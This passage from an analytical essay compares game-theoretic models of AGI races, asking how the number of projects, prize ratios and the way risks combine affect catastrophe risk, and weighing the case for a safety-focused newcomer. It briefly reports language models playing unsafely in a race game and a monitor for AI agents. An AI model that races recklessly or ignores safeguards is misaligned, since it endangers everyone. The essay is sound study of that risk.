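Finally, Gan assumes that the industry's hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of projects. Each of three projects carries a third of the hazard, and if a fourth joins, each carries a quarter, even though no project's system has changed. This resembles the winner-only rule more than the rule of independent chances. The assumption isolates how projects react to one another, and Gan says that it doesn't estimate how much physical danger a real newcomer would add. If a fourth project instead added as much hazard as each of the first three and nobody changed pace, the risk would rise from 75% to 84%. When newcomers add hazard in this way, projects may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, with one to five projects.

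### A split laboratory and a new one

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a fixed pool of resources, which fits the case where researchers leave a company to found another, then hire staff and rent chips that existing projects would have used. Gan's additional projects are more like a government programme that builds its own data centres. Most newcomers fall somewhere in between. They raise new money but spend much of it competing for the same chips and the same few thousand specialists.

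In the invented example, whether a fourth project takes resources from the other three or brings its own mainly affects timing. The risk rises from 32% to 33% either way. But the average wait falls from 6.3 years to 6.0 if the four share the old total, and to 4.5 years if the fourth adds as much as each of the others already has. People who think the world needs more time to prepare should therefore worry more about a project that brings its own resources.

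Gan's formulas give a slightly different answer. If four projects shared the computing power of three, each would still spend 95% of its share on capability research. They would need 16 months instead of 15, and the risk would be about 79% instead of 81%. Below the 95% limit, a project's computing power does not affect its arrival date. If two projects each had 1.5 times as much computing power, they would spend about 7% of it on capability research instead of 11% and still finish on the same date as before.

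The models give different results on this because only Gan's lets projects give resources to customers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, resources can go only to speed or safety, so a project with more of them becomes faster, safer or both. In Gan's model, a project that has reached the pace it wants gives its surplus to customers. If a government cut the computing power of Gan's three racing projects by a third, they would keep their pace by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the whole cut would fall on customers. Real companies would find this harder because their customers pay for the chips.

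## When more rivals make each project more careful

In the races described so far, an additional rival gave the existing projects more reason to hurry. More projects could lower the total risk in the private-information case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, but only because the winner was likely to be stronger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes a race in which a second project creates the danger and later ones can reduce it.

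### A threshold that all projects share

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere applied to both the American and German projects. The laws of physics were the same for both, so if the danger began at a certain explosive power, whether the atmosphere ignited would depend on the most powerful bomb. Polborn applies this idea to AI. Each project chooses how loosely to restrain its system, for example how much it lets the system do independently. Looser restraint makes the system stronger, but if any project loosens restraint to a critical level, a catastrophe follows. That level is the same for all projects, and nobody knows it in advance.

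Let x be a project's looseness and F(x) the probability that the critical level is no higher than x. Total risk is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest x any project chooses. This is the least-careful-project rule from earlier, except that projects now choose how careful to be.

If there is no catastrophe, the projects compete for a prize, and project i wins it with probability

x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_N^α).

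The exponent α measures how much a system's strength affects its chance of winning. If α is 1, a system twice as strong as its only rival wins two-thirds of the time. If α is very large, the strongest system almost always wins. As in the last section's invented example, everyone gets −1 in a catastrophe; otherwise, the winner gets the prize ratio v and the losers get 0.

Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Polborn interprets this as a prize ratio of zero, since winning would not justify any risk. Compton later said he would stop only if the chance of disaster exceeded about three in a million, so he put some value on winning.

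### Why the most reckless project sets the level

Suppose one project restrains its system more tightly than a rival does. The extra caution lowers its chance of winning but doesn't make the world safer, because the rival's looser system determines the risk. The project therefore does better by loosening its restraints to match the rival's. In any equilibrium where projects don't choose at random, they all restrain their systems equally, even if some want to win much more than others.

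That level is stable only if no project wants to go further. The project with the highest prize ratio has the most to gain from going further, so if it is willing to stop there, the others are too. How dangerous the best equilibrium is therefore depends only on that project's prize ratio.

It is also always an equilibrium for every project to drop all restraint, because a project that holds back alone loses strength without preventing anything. Polborn still focuses on the safest equilibrium, following the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who argued that people in this kind of game would naturally settle on the best one. Projects could also avoid the worse equilibria if they moved one after another.

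### Why a third rival can help

If all the projects are at the same level and α is 1, loosening its restraints by 1% raises the keenest project's chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points with one rival, 0.22 with two and 0.09 with nine. The gain shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest with many competitors.

The expected loss from the additional risk falls more slowly. In a catastrophe, the project loses its survival, worth 1, and its chance of the prize, worth v/N. As the field grows, the chance of the prize is worth less, but survival is still worth 1 because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", however many others die.

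The keenest project stops loosening when

α × (N − 1)v / (N(N + v)) = ε(x),

where ε(x) is the percentage fall in the probability of survival caused by a 1% loosening. The fraction on the left is the contest term, C. Polborn's worked example assumes that risk rises in proportion to looseness, which gives a total risk of αC/(1 + αC). The table applies this formula with α = 1.

| Projects | Contest term, v = 0.2 | Total risk | Contest term, v = 3 | Total risk |
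|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.045 | 4.3% | 0.30 | 23.1% |
| 3 | 0.042 | 4.0% | 0.33 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0.036 | 3.4% | 0.32 | 24.3% |
| 5 | 0.031 | 3.0% | 0.30 | 23.1% |
| 10 | 0.018 | 1.7% | 0.21 | 17.2% |

A lone project takes no risk because it wins the prize anyway. The second project therefore creates all of the danger, and adding more projects never removes it completely.

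Total risk is highest with two projects when the prize ratio is 0.2, but three projects are riskier than two when the ratio is 3. In both cases, adding a third project reduces what a project gains from slightly loosening its precautions by 11%. It also reduces what a project would lose in a catastrophe, but by only 3% at a ratio of 0.2 and by 20% at a ratio of 3, because a larger prize makes up more of that loss.

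Treating N as continuous and setting the derivative of the contest term to zero shows that it peaks at

N = 1 + √(1 + v).

The riskiest number of projects is two if v is below 1, three if v is between 1 and 5, and four if v is between 5 and 11. The contest term returns to its two-project value at N = v + 2, so in this example a field of more than v + 2 projects is safer than a race between two.

### How large is the prize?

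Polborn's claim that two is the worst number of projects applies to prize ratios up to 1, which Polborn calls a mild restriction. A project with a ratio of 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. Polborn argues that almost everyone would refuse such a bet.

That is convincing for a founder who expects to live comfortably after losing, but less so for a company that would go bankrupt or a government that expects a rival's AGI to end its independence. The restriction is easier to judge on the enmity scale from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a project with enmity e values a rival's safe success at 1 − e. The prize ratio is then e/(1 − e), which is 1 at an enmity of 0.5 and 3 at an enmity of 0.75. Two projects are the worst case only if the keenest one considers a rival's safe victory at least as close to its own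 victory as to a disaster.

Risk can be high even when the prize is small, if the contest strongly rewards strength (a high α). With two projects and a prize ratio of 0.1, total risk in Polborn's example is 7% if α is 3 and 42% if α is 30. At a high enough α, every project drops all restraint, however little it values winning.

The benefit of a third project is also easily lost if that project is keener than the other two. Suppose two projects, each with a prize ratio of 0.2, have a total risk of 4.3%. Adding a third with the same ratio lowers the risk to 4.0%, but adding one with a ratio of 0.22 leaves it almost unchanged, and adding one with a ratio of 1 raises it to 14%.

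### Large leaps and loss of restraint

The proof that two is the worst number of projects covers only small loosenings of restraints, but a project might loosen its restraints a lot at once. In Polborn's example with v = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives a risk of 21% for ten projects. At that level, any of them would gain by loosening its restraints by a tenth in one step. If we also require that no project gain from such a large step, the equilibrium risk rises to 34%. This is still below the 42% for two projects, but adding the other eight reduces risk much less than the formula suggests.

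A different relationship between looseness and risk can reverse the result. Suppose the current level is safe and any step beyond it, small or large, carries a risk of about 12%. The prize ratio is 0.2, α is 3, and the largest possible leap makes a system ten times as strong, so the project that takes it will almost certainly win unless there is a catastrophe. The leap is worth about 0.055 to that project.

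If two projects hold back, each can expect half of the 0.2 prize, or 0.1, so neither wants to leap. Three projects can each expect 0.067 and also hold back. With four, each can expect only 0.05, and leaping becomes worthwhile. A project with many rivals expects only a small share of the prize, so it has more to gain from taking all of it. More projects therefore help only if each decision is a small adjustment, and releasing a much more capable system may not be one.

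The possibility that everyone drops restraint also matters more in a larger field. In the table for v = 0.2, total risk is 3.0% with five projects and 4.3% with two. Suppose each project independently has a 1% chance of dropping all restraint, and that if any project does so, the risk of catastrophe is 50%. Total risk is then 5.3% in both cases, because the larger field has more projects that might drop restraint, which offsets the greater care each one normally takes.

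Experiments have not settled whether more rivals make each project more careful. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play an AI race with three to five players. Unsafe play did not consistently rise or fall with group size, and the pattern varied by model.

### The same contest term when risks add up

In the variant where each newcomer brings its own hazard, Gan gives every project the hazard it would have in a field of three. A project then accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard by at least

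3r + 3κ × (N − 1)v / (N(N + v)).

The fraction is Polborn's contest term. Neither paper makes this comparison, which comes from rewriting Gan's formula in terms of the prize ratio. The term appears in both models because each project weighs a better chance of winning the prize against a harm that is equally bad for it however many rivals it has.

At Gan's prize ratio of 3, the hurdle is highest with three projects. Gan plots the resulting risks but doesn't give the numbers, so the table shows approximate values recalculated from the model's equations.

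| Projects | Hurdle (% a month) | Capability research | Total risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33% | 4% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 34% | 56% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 8.0 | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 34% | 87% |

Each project slows down when a fourth joins, and again when a fifth does, but total risk keeps rising. When the fourth joins, each project reduces its own hazard by about 5%. Because the hazards add up, each would have to reduce it by a quarter to keep total risk at 75%. Gan did not prove that total risk keeps rising with more than five projects or with other figures.

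Greater care lowers the total risk in one model but not in the other because the models combine the projects' risks differently. With a shared threshold, a new project that is as careful as the others adds no danger of its own, so the total falls whenever they all become more careful. When the risks add up, each new project adds danger, and the total falls only if greater care more than offsets it. If the projects in Polborn's example kept the levels they chose for v = 0.2 but each faced its own independent threshold, total risk would be 8.5% for two projects and 14% for five, even though each of the five is more careful.

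The choice of rule affects other conclusions too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied a contest in which projects buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. They solved the model under two rules, one with independent risks and one with risk only from the winner. Under both, making computing power more expensive for two identical projects reduced the risk only if performance grew faster than safety as spending increased. But their results on which of two different projects to subsidise depended on the rule.

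It is reasonable to assume a shared threshold if AGI becomes dangerous at about the same level of autonomy or capability no matter who builds it. Adding the projects' risks together makes more sense if each project can make its own fatal mistake. Today's models share some failures but not others, so a new project might make its rivals more careful and still raise the total risk.

### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

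The LessWrong post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, written largely with Nuño Sempere, gives other conditions under which projects have less reason to race. It begins with two projects that each divide their resources between safety and speed. If the project that puts more into speed always wins, either can turn a certain loss into a certain win by putting in slightly more than its rival. Winning is almost always worth the tiny loss of safety, so both keep moving resources from safety to speed.

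The post removes this cliff by letting the chance of winning change smoothly. Let p be a project's chance of finishing first, s the chance that its AGI is safe if it does, and t the chance that its rival's AGI is safe. The project values its own safe AGI at 1, its rival's at b and an unsafe one at 0. Its expected payoff is

ps + (1 − p)bt,

and it gains from moving resources to speed only if

(percentage fall in s) / (percentage rise in p) < 1 − bt/s.

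The right-hand side is the share of the expected value that the project would lose if its rival won. Suppose both projects have an 80% chance of building a safe system, and each values the other's success three-quarters as much as its own. The right-hand side is then 0.25. Suppose also that moving some researchers would raise a project's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, a relative rise of 2%, and lower its chance of building a safe system from 80% to 79.2%, a relative fall of 1%. The left-hand side is then 0.5, which is more than 0.25, so the project should leave the researchers where they are.

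If the rival had only a 40% chance of building a safe system, the right-hand side would be 0.625 and the project should move resources from safety to speed. If the rival were so careful that the project preferred it to win, the right-hand side would be negative, and the project should move resources to safety instead. Two projects therefore compete less on speed if each values the other's success and trusts its precautions.

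Speeding up a project can also lower total risk when its rival is reckless. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of winning and an 80% chance of building a safe system, while its rival has a 20% chance of building a safe one. If the project copied the rival's priorities completely, its chance of winning would rise to 50%, but its chance of building a safe system would fall to 20%. The post's original answer to this kind of case was wrong, and a commenter corrected it. If the project doesn't mind who builds a safe AGI, and its chance of winning and its safety both change linearly as it moves resources from safety to speed, it should move them until its chance of winning reaches 25%. Its own safety then falls to 57.5%, but total risk falls from 74% to 71%. The calculation assumes that the rival doesn't respond.

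Another commenter thought that a small lead rarely decides everything in real races, because nobody knows who will win and a company that comes second can still earn a lot. A different participant was less optimistic and pictured a race of hundreds of rounds, in which a project that invests more in capabilities gets more money and power for the next round. A small lead would then matter more than the model assumes, because it would also help fund the project's next advance.

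The post's condition covers two projects but can be extended to more. Suppose N equally safe and equally strong projects compete in Polborn's contest with α = 1. A 1% increase in strength raises a project's chance of winning by 0.5% of its current value if there are two projects, 0.67% if there are three and 0.9% if there are ten. The left-hand side of the condition therefore falls as projects are added, and speed becomes more attractive. In this extension, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model but not in Polborn's, a project's own precautions matter only if it wins.

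## The case for and against a careful newcomer

In most of the models so far, the added project resembles the existing ones, but people who found an AGI project for the sake of safety expect theirs to be more careful. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

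The case for a careful newcomer rests on four premises: that AGI is coming anyway, that the newcomer may finish first, that its system would be safer than the one it displaces, and that working at the frontier gives more weight to its safety research and warnings. The last premise could hold even if the newcomer never won, so refuting the other three alone would not defeat the case.

### What the newcomer has to outweigh

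Suppose that some project is certain to build AGI and that only the first system matters. The existing projects have a risk of R, which is the probability that the winner's system causes a catastrophe if one of them wins. The newcomer has a risk of q and wins with probability w. Its entry also raises the others' risk by d. Total risk then changes from R to

wq + (1 − w)(R + d),

so the newcomer lowers it only if

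w(R − q) > (1 − w)d.

The left-hand side is the benefit of displacement, and the right-hand side is the harm the newcomer does when it loses.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose R is 20%, q is 10% and w is 20%. If the others don't react (d = 0), total risk falls from 20% to 18%. But the others still win four times out of five, so a rise of 2.5 percentage points in their risk, or one-eighth, cancels the benefit, even though the newcomer is half as risky as they were.

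If each project adds an independent chance of disaster, the same newcomer raises total risk from 20% to 28% even with d = 0. To keep total risk at 20%, it would have to reduce its rivals' risk from 20% to about 11%. Someone who isn't sure which rule applies would need to be at least 80% confident in the winner-only rule before expecting this newcomer to help.

The newcomer's effect on total risk also depends on which project it displaces. Suppose two projects are equally likely to win, one with a 10% risk and the other with a 30% risk, so total risk is 20%. A newcomer with a 10% risk and a 20% chance of winning lowers the total to 18% if it takes that chance equally from both. If it takes all of it from the safer project, perhaps because they compete for the same safety-minded researchers and investors, total risk stays at 20%.

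### Is AGI coming anyway?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith went to work for Anthropic even though he thinks AI has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that benefits such as better medicine and economic growth don't currently justify the risk. He thought the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might build it instead.

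This makes the first premise very hard to satisfy. Suppose the existing projects have only an 80% chance of building AGI, because governments might stop them or the technology might stall, but adding the newcomer makes AGI certain. In the example with d = 0, total risk is then 16% without the newcomer and 18% with it. The newcomer lowers total risk in this example only if AGI was more than 90% likely without it.

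Founders who believe that AGI is coming regardless may help to make that true. Each can treat the other projects as fixed, while the others do the same. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 independent laboratories founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and many may never become AGI projects. But one of the best known, Safe Superintelligence, says that its only goal and product is "a safe superintelligence". Each such company gives the next founder another reason to believe that others will build AGI anyway.

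This looks like an argument for staying out, because that is the policy one would want every developer to follow. Carlsmith answered that some current and potential developers apparently intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does. If their decisions don't depend on the same reasoning, a careful group can't get them to stay out by staying out itself.

That is a reasonable answer to the demand that a careful company shut down on its own. It is a weaker argument for starting a new company, because doing so has drawbacks that staying in business doesn't. Any later agreement to stop would have to include one more developer, whose investors would lose money from the agreement.

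### Can a careful project win?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that "those prepared to throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first. If precautions take time, a newcomer can't choose q and w separately, because the care that makes its victory valuable also makes it less likely to win.

The contest in Gan's model, where each month of head start improves a project's odds against a rival by about 8%, can show how large this effect might be. Suppose a newcomer joins three equally fast projects, each with a 20% risk. If it copied them, it would have the same risk and a 25% chance of winning. Suppose also that every six months it spends on extra care halves its risk, a rate invented for this example, and that only the risk from the winner's system counts.

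| Additional care (months) | Chance of winning | Newcomer's risk | Fall in total risk if d = 0 (points) | Value of d that cancels it (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 18% | 10% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 12% | 5% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 5% | 1.25% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The benefit peaks at about 1.9 points, when the newcomer takes nine additional months. A newcomer that takes two additional years is nearly safe, but it wins so rarely that its safety barely reduces the total risk. Displacement therefore removes less than a tenth of the total risk in this example, even if the newcomer chooses the best amount of care and nobody reacts to it.

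Better safety methods may not remove a careful newcomer's handicap. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post, argues that without regulation, only cautious companies would adopt methods that slow them down. Reckless companies would pull ahead, and their lead would grow because more capable companies progress faster. The post concludes that, of the scenarios it considers, strong safety research with weak governance would tend to produce the most reckless leading company.

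But precautions don't always slow a company down. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) points out that techniques for making models more helpful and honest are often commercially valuable. One of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Even a reckless company has a reason to adopt a method that improves its product. The forum post's argument applies mainly to precautions that only cause delay, such as holding back a release for more tests, and these may matter most near the end of a race.

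### Would the newcomer's system be safer?

How much safer a careful team can be depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic's essay distinguishes three possibilities. In the optimistic case, existing techniques are largely sufficient, so R and q are both small and displacement barely reduces risk. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so q is about as high as R and displacement also barely reduces risk. The newcomer's care makes a large difference only in the intermediate cases, where alignment is difficult but a serious effort can succeed.

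Anthropic doesn't claim to know which case is real. It says developers should act as if they might be in the pessimistic case until they have enough evidence that they aren't, because that case could look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. A founder who accepts this should give substantial weight to the possibility that q is no lower than R.

The newcomer's risk may also rise after its founding. In *Anthropic*, a published note on the essay, Matuschak found the case unpersuasive partly because it doesn't discuss incentives. He argued that founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all have enormous reasons to accelerate, so a claim that they won't needs much more support. A company that intends to keep q at 10% needs investors who will tolerate the delay when a rival is about to release a better model.

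Employees' shares are one source of this pressure. A commenter on Carlsmith's post asked why he felt comfortable owning part of the company when he would be evaluating Claude's character, since he could lose a lot of money if he found that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for a decision as costly as leaving the race. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

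Another employee said they had never noticed their shares affecting their judgement, and worried more about other influences, such as their social environment and a stable, high-status job. Somebody replied that people often don't notice what influences them. Another suggestion was that shares could make a safety advocate more persuasive inside the company, because colleagues would know the advocate also stood to lose money. None of this measures how large the bias is, but selling the shares would remove only one cause of it, since an employee would still have a salary, friends at work and a belief in the mission.

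Keeping up with rivals also takes resources from the work that is supposed to make the newcomer safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses Carlsmith's picture of two advancing lines. The first is how capable the best systems are, and the second is how capable a system can be while people can still handle it safely. Developers have to keep the first line below the second and know how large the gap is. According to the paper, measuring that gap is a large part of safety research, and a developer that races has less time and labour for it. A newcomer that needs to stay near the frontier to matter may therefore end up with a higher q than its founders expected.

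### Research and warnings from the frontier

A newcomer that loses can still lower total risk if it makes its rivals safer, so that d is negative. In the example with a 20% chance of winning, displacement removes 2 points, and reducing the rivals' risk by 2.5 points would remove another 2. Influence on rivals can therefore matter as much as winning, and it makes up nearly all of the case for a newcomer with little chance of winning.

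Anthropic gives several reasons for doing safety research on the most advanced models. Some serious problems may appear only when systems are close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how these methods change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from studying them. Anthropic adds that ordinary access to another company's model isn't enough, because studying a model's internal workings or retraining it requires a developer's level of control.

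This is a good argument that some safety researchers need access to frontier models, but it doesn't show that they need a new company. They could join an existing developer or study openly released models, although the second option limits them to the best model anyone has released. A founder would need to show that the research could not happen in either of these ways, or would be much worse.

A newcomer could also build safety tools without trying to win the race. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on an AI that would monitor other companies' AI agents. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported in September 2026 that LawZero would use the money (in Canadian dollars) to hire researchers and secure its own computing power. By comparison, Singh puts Safe Superintelligence's total funding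 at $8 billion.

LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect its work from market and government pressure. That may help keep q low, but it doesn't rule out competition between countries. Canada's AI minister justified the funding partly by saying it strengthened the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A monitoring system also has to keep up with the agents it monitors, so LawZero may need access to other developers' most advanced systems.

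Good safety research lowers the risk from rival projects only if they use it. Matuschak asked why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety publications, and how Anthropic's actions would affect them. Part of the answer is that some safety techniques are commercially valuable, but that incentive is strongest for techniques that rivals might have developed for profit anyway. A newcomer contributes more when it discovers something useful that nobody else had a reason to look for and gets its rivals to adopt it.

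The same difficulty affects warnings. Anthropic says that if AI safety turns out to be unsolvable, its role will be to provide evidence of this and "sound the alarm". Commercial success matters for this role because, according to Anthropic's constitution, it pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. But success also makes the company a stronger competitor.

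A commenter on the forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* thought that hardly anyone would take a shutdown seriously unless the company was OpenAI or Anthropic. If a weaker company stopped for safety reasons, the commenter argued, most people would assume it was making excuses for its losses. A newcomer may therefore have to become one of the leaders before its warning is credible, and by then it may have spent years adding to the competitive pressure on other developers.

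Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world overall, although he is less sure than he would like. He expects a frontier company to be unusually able to set good industry practices, share evidence of danger and support regulation. But he distrusts stories about its impact that require it to do these things at great cost to its business.

### What raises the others' risk

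A newcomer can make its rivals more dangerous by bringing AGI forward. David Tan, a finance researcher, provides a simple way to weigh this against its safety research in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The paper assumes that a system is safe with probability

π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is how fast the research succeeds. The risk is therefore e^(−λτ). Starting from a risk of 20%, suppose a newcomer's publications make everyone's safety research 10% faster, but its entry shortens the available time by 10%. The rivals' risk rises slightly, to 20.3%. If the time shrinks by only 5%, their risk falls to 18.6%. Under this formula, the newcomer helps its rivals only if λ rises by proportionally more than enough to make up for the fall in τ.

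The rivals may also hurry because they have another competitor. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53% with two projects, 75% with three and 81% with four. If we treat these figures as the risks of equally fast projects under the winner-only rule, and give a careful newcomer the same chance of winning as each rival, a third project lowers total risk only if its own risk is below about 9%. For a fourth project, the threshold is about 57%, because the first three were already racing hard and its entry adds less to their risk. This calculation mixes two models and generously assumes that care doesn't slow the newcomer down, but it shows how much more careful an early entrant may need to be than a later one. Under Polborn's assumptions, by contrast, d could be negative even without new safety research, because an additional rival can make the others more careful.

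Talent and money are harder to assess. An AGI project founded on safety grounds may attract people who would otherwise have done safety research elsewhere, or who wouldn't have worked on AGI at all. Carlsmith feels worse about the present AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also takes seriously the worry that Anthropic has absorbed too much of the safety community. People in that community might start to think alike, or hesitate to criticise a company where so many of their friends work.

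Anthropic says that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress. But safety research can also advance capabilities. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) adds this problem to Tan's model. The paper proposes an intermediary that arranges for AGI projects to share computing power, data and technical discoveries, and charges a fee to fund alignment research. Sharing brings the projects closer to deployment, so it increases the expected damage unless the alignment research offsets the increase.

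If a fraction ρ of the research actually improves capabilities, that fraction speeds up the race, and only the remaining 1 − ρ speeds up learning about safety. When ρ is high enough, expanding the scheme makes matters worse. A newcomer that shares its methods faces the same problem without the fee. It should consider how much each publication helps safety relative to capabilities, which is hard to tell from the publication's label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a disputed case, because it is an alignment method that also makes AI products more valuable.

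An AGI project can also produce more AGI projects. OpenAI's former chief scientist founded Safe Superintelligence, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer founded Thinking Machines Lab. Suppose the newcomer in the independent-chance example has a 50% chance of producing a spin-off with a 20% risk of its own. Total risk then rises from 28% to about 35%. The newcomer's founders may not control the spin-off, but it is still a consequence of their decision to start a project if it wouldn't otherwise have existed.

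### The Saviour's Trap

Believing that one's own project is safer can itself be a reason to hurry. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap" and derives it from a race between two projects. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it and D the cost of a catastrophe to each project. The loser gets nothing from a safe AGI but suffers equally in a catastrophe. Deploying first is therefore worth

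πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)D. If both systems are equally safe, the catastrophe term is the same in both cases and cancels out. A project prefers to go first as soon as V exceeds I/π, however terrible a catastrophe would be.

The catastrophe term no longer cancels out if a project thinks that its own system is safer than its rival's. The advantage of going first becomes

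π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The final term is the "saviour premium", the harm that the project expects to prevent by keeping its rival from going first. It lowers the value at which the project deploys to

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

If deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each project 50, a project that gives both systems an 80% chance of being safe deploys when AGI is worth at least 12.5. If it believes its own system has a 90% chance, it deploys at 5.6. If a catastrophe instead costs 100, the project that believes itself safer deploys at any positive value, even though AGI would have to be worth 22.2 for deployment to be better than nobody building it. A project that believes itself safer therefore has more reason to move early the more it fears disaster.

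This needn't be a mistake. If a rival is about to deploy a more dangerous system and nobody can stop it, the world is better off when the safer project goes first, provided its success prevents the rival from causing a catastrophe later. But Tan's comparison omits the option of waiting while the rival isn't ready. A project with a real safety advantage should use that time, and it falls into the trap if it assumes that every delay lets its rival win.

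Hurrying can also erase the safety advantage that justified it. Suppose a project would have a 10% risk after ten months of safety research, compared with 20% for its rival. Under Tan's formula for safety, stopping the research after seven months raises the project's risk to 20%, so finishing before the rival would no longer reduce the danger.

Two projects can fall into the trap together. If each has an 80% chance of building a safe system but believes its chance is 90%, both will deploy at 5.6 instead of 12.5. Tan describes this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanisms differ because the curse needs no competition, while the saviour premium arises from a comparison with a rival. Tan also expects that real differences in safety spending could create the premium even if both projects are right about who is safer.

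### Why founders may overestimate their own safety

If every founder believes that q is below R, at least one must be wrong, because the projects can't all be safer than the average of their rivals. Each founder may still believe it honestly, since founders know their own intentions and safety plans in detail but see their rivals mostly through products, public statements and the complaints of people who left.

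Tan gives Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as examples of companies whose leaders use a belief that they are safer than their competitors to justify speeding up AI development. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker than Tan suggests. The reasons quoted from its chief executive, Sam Altman, are that gradual releases help society adapt and that American leadership protects against authoritarian alternatives. Neither is a direct claim that OpenAI is safer than other American companies. Public statements also help recruit staff and reassure governments, so they don't show how much a belief in being safer influences leaders' decisions.

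The unilateralist's curse can also affect the decision to found a project. If ten teams are considering it, each might have a true risk of 20%, the same as the existing projects. Suppose their estimates of their own risk have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The most optimistic team will on average put its risk at about 12%. If only that team goes ahead, it will sincerely believe it is much safer than its rivals, even though its risk is the same as theirs.

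Founders can correct for this by discounting their apparent advantage. If real differences between teams vary as much as the errors in their estimates, a team that seems 10 points safer than average should expect to be only 5 points safer. In the original example, this raises q from 10% to 15%, and a rise of 1.25 points in the others' risk would cancel the benefit. But discounting doesn't establish whether the remaining advantage is real. The people best placed to judge that may be rivals' employees or outside evaluators who have seen several companies' safety work.

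Another test is whether the founders can say in advance what would make them stop. *A frontier AI company should shut down* asks people who think a safety-minded company should close under some conditions, but not yet, to name those conditions, explain how anyone would recognise them, and give a reason to believe the company would follow through.

Karnofsky once put a careful team's chance of disaster above 90% and later contributed to Claude's constitution. In an interview that a commenter quoted under Carlsmith's post, he said he personally would stop if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the system might be dangerous but the evidence was unclear, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments or other companies to act. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day need to leave the race on its own, and he wishes he were more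 confident that it would.

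## Whether one project's restraint slows the others

A careful project does far more good if its rivals slow down in response. If they speed up instead, its restraint mainly improves their chance of winning. Theorists have found conditions for both responses, including the number of projects.

### When rivals follow and when they take advantage

Suppose that several equally fast projects are racing in Gan's model of the takeoff period, and one of them slows down slightly. Gan shows that the others then slow down too if

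v > N(N − 2),

and speed up if the prize ratio v is smaller than that.

When one project slows down, every rival's chance of winning the prize rises. Each rival then has more reason for caution, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe. But speed may also become more rewarding, because a month's head start adds most to a project's chance of winning when that chance is close to 50%. With two projects, the rival's chance starts at 50% and rises above it, so the rival always slows down too. With ten, each rival's chance starts at 10% and rises towards 50%, so the rival slows down only if the prize is huge.

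The table gives the prize ratio above which rivals slow down. The last column extends Gan's formula to a project that slows so much it has almost no chance of winning.

| Projects | One slows slightly | One almost stops |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 | 80 | 71 |

An additional project can therefore reverse the response. When the prize ratio v is 4, the rivals of a restrained project slow down if the field has three projects and speed up if it has four. For a slight slowdown, the response reverses at N = 1 + √(1 + v) projects. In Gan's variant where each newcomer brings its own hazard, the hurdle for slowing down is highest at this same number. When one project drops back, the others face conditions similar to a race with fewer rivals, and above that number, projects are less cautious when they have fewer rivals.

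Gan's baseline of three projects and a prize ratio of 3 lies exactly on the line, so a tiny slowdown by one project has no effect on its rivals, but a larger one makes them slow down too. Before any project slows down, each uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, and the total risk is 75%.

| Restrained project's research share | Rivals' research share | Total risk | Total risk if all three adopt the restrained share | Part of the common rule's benefit |
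|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
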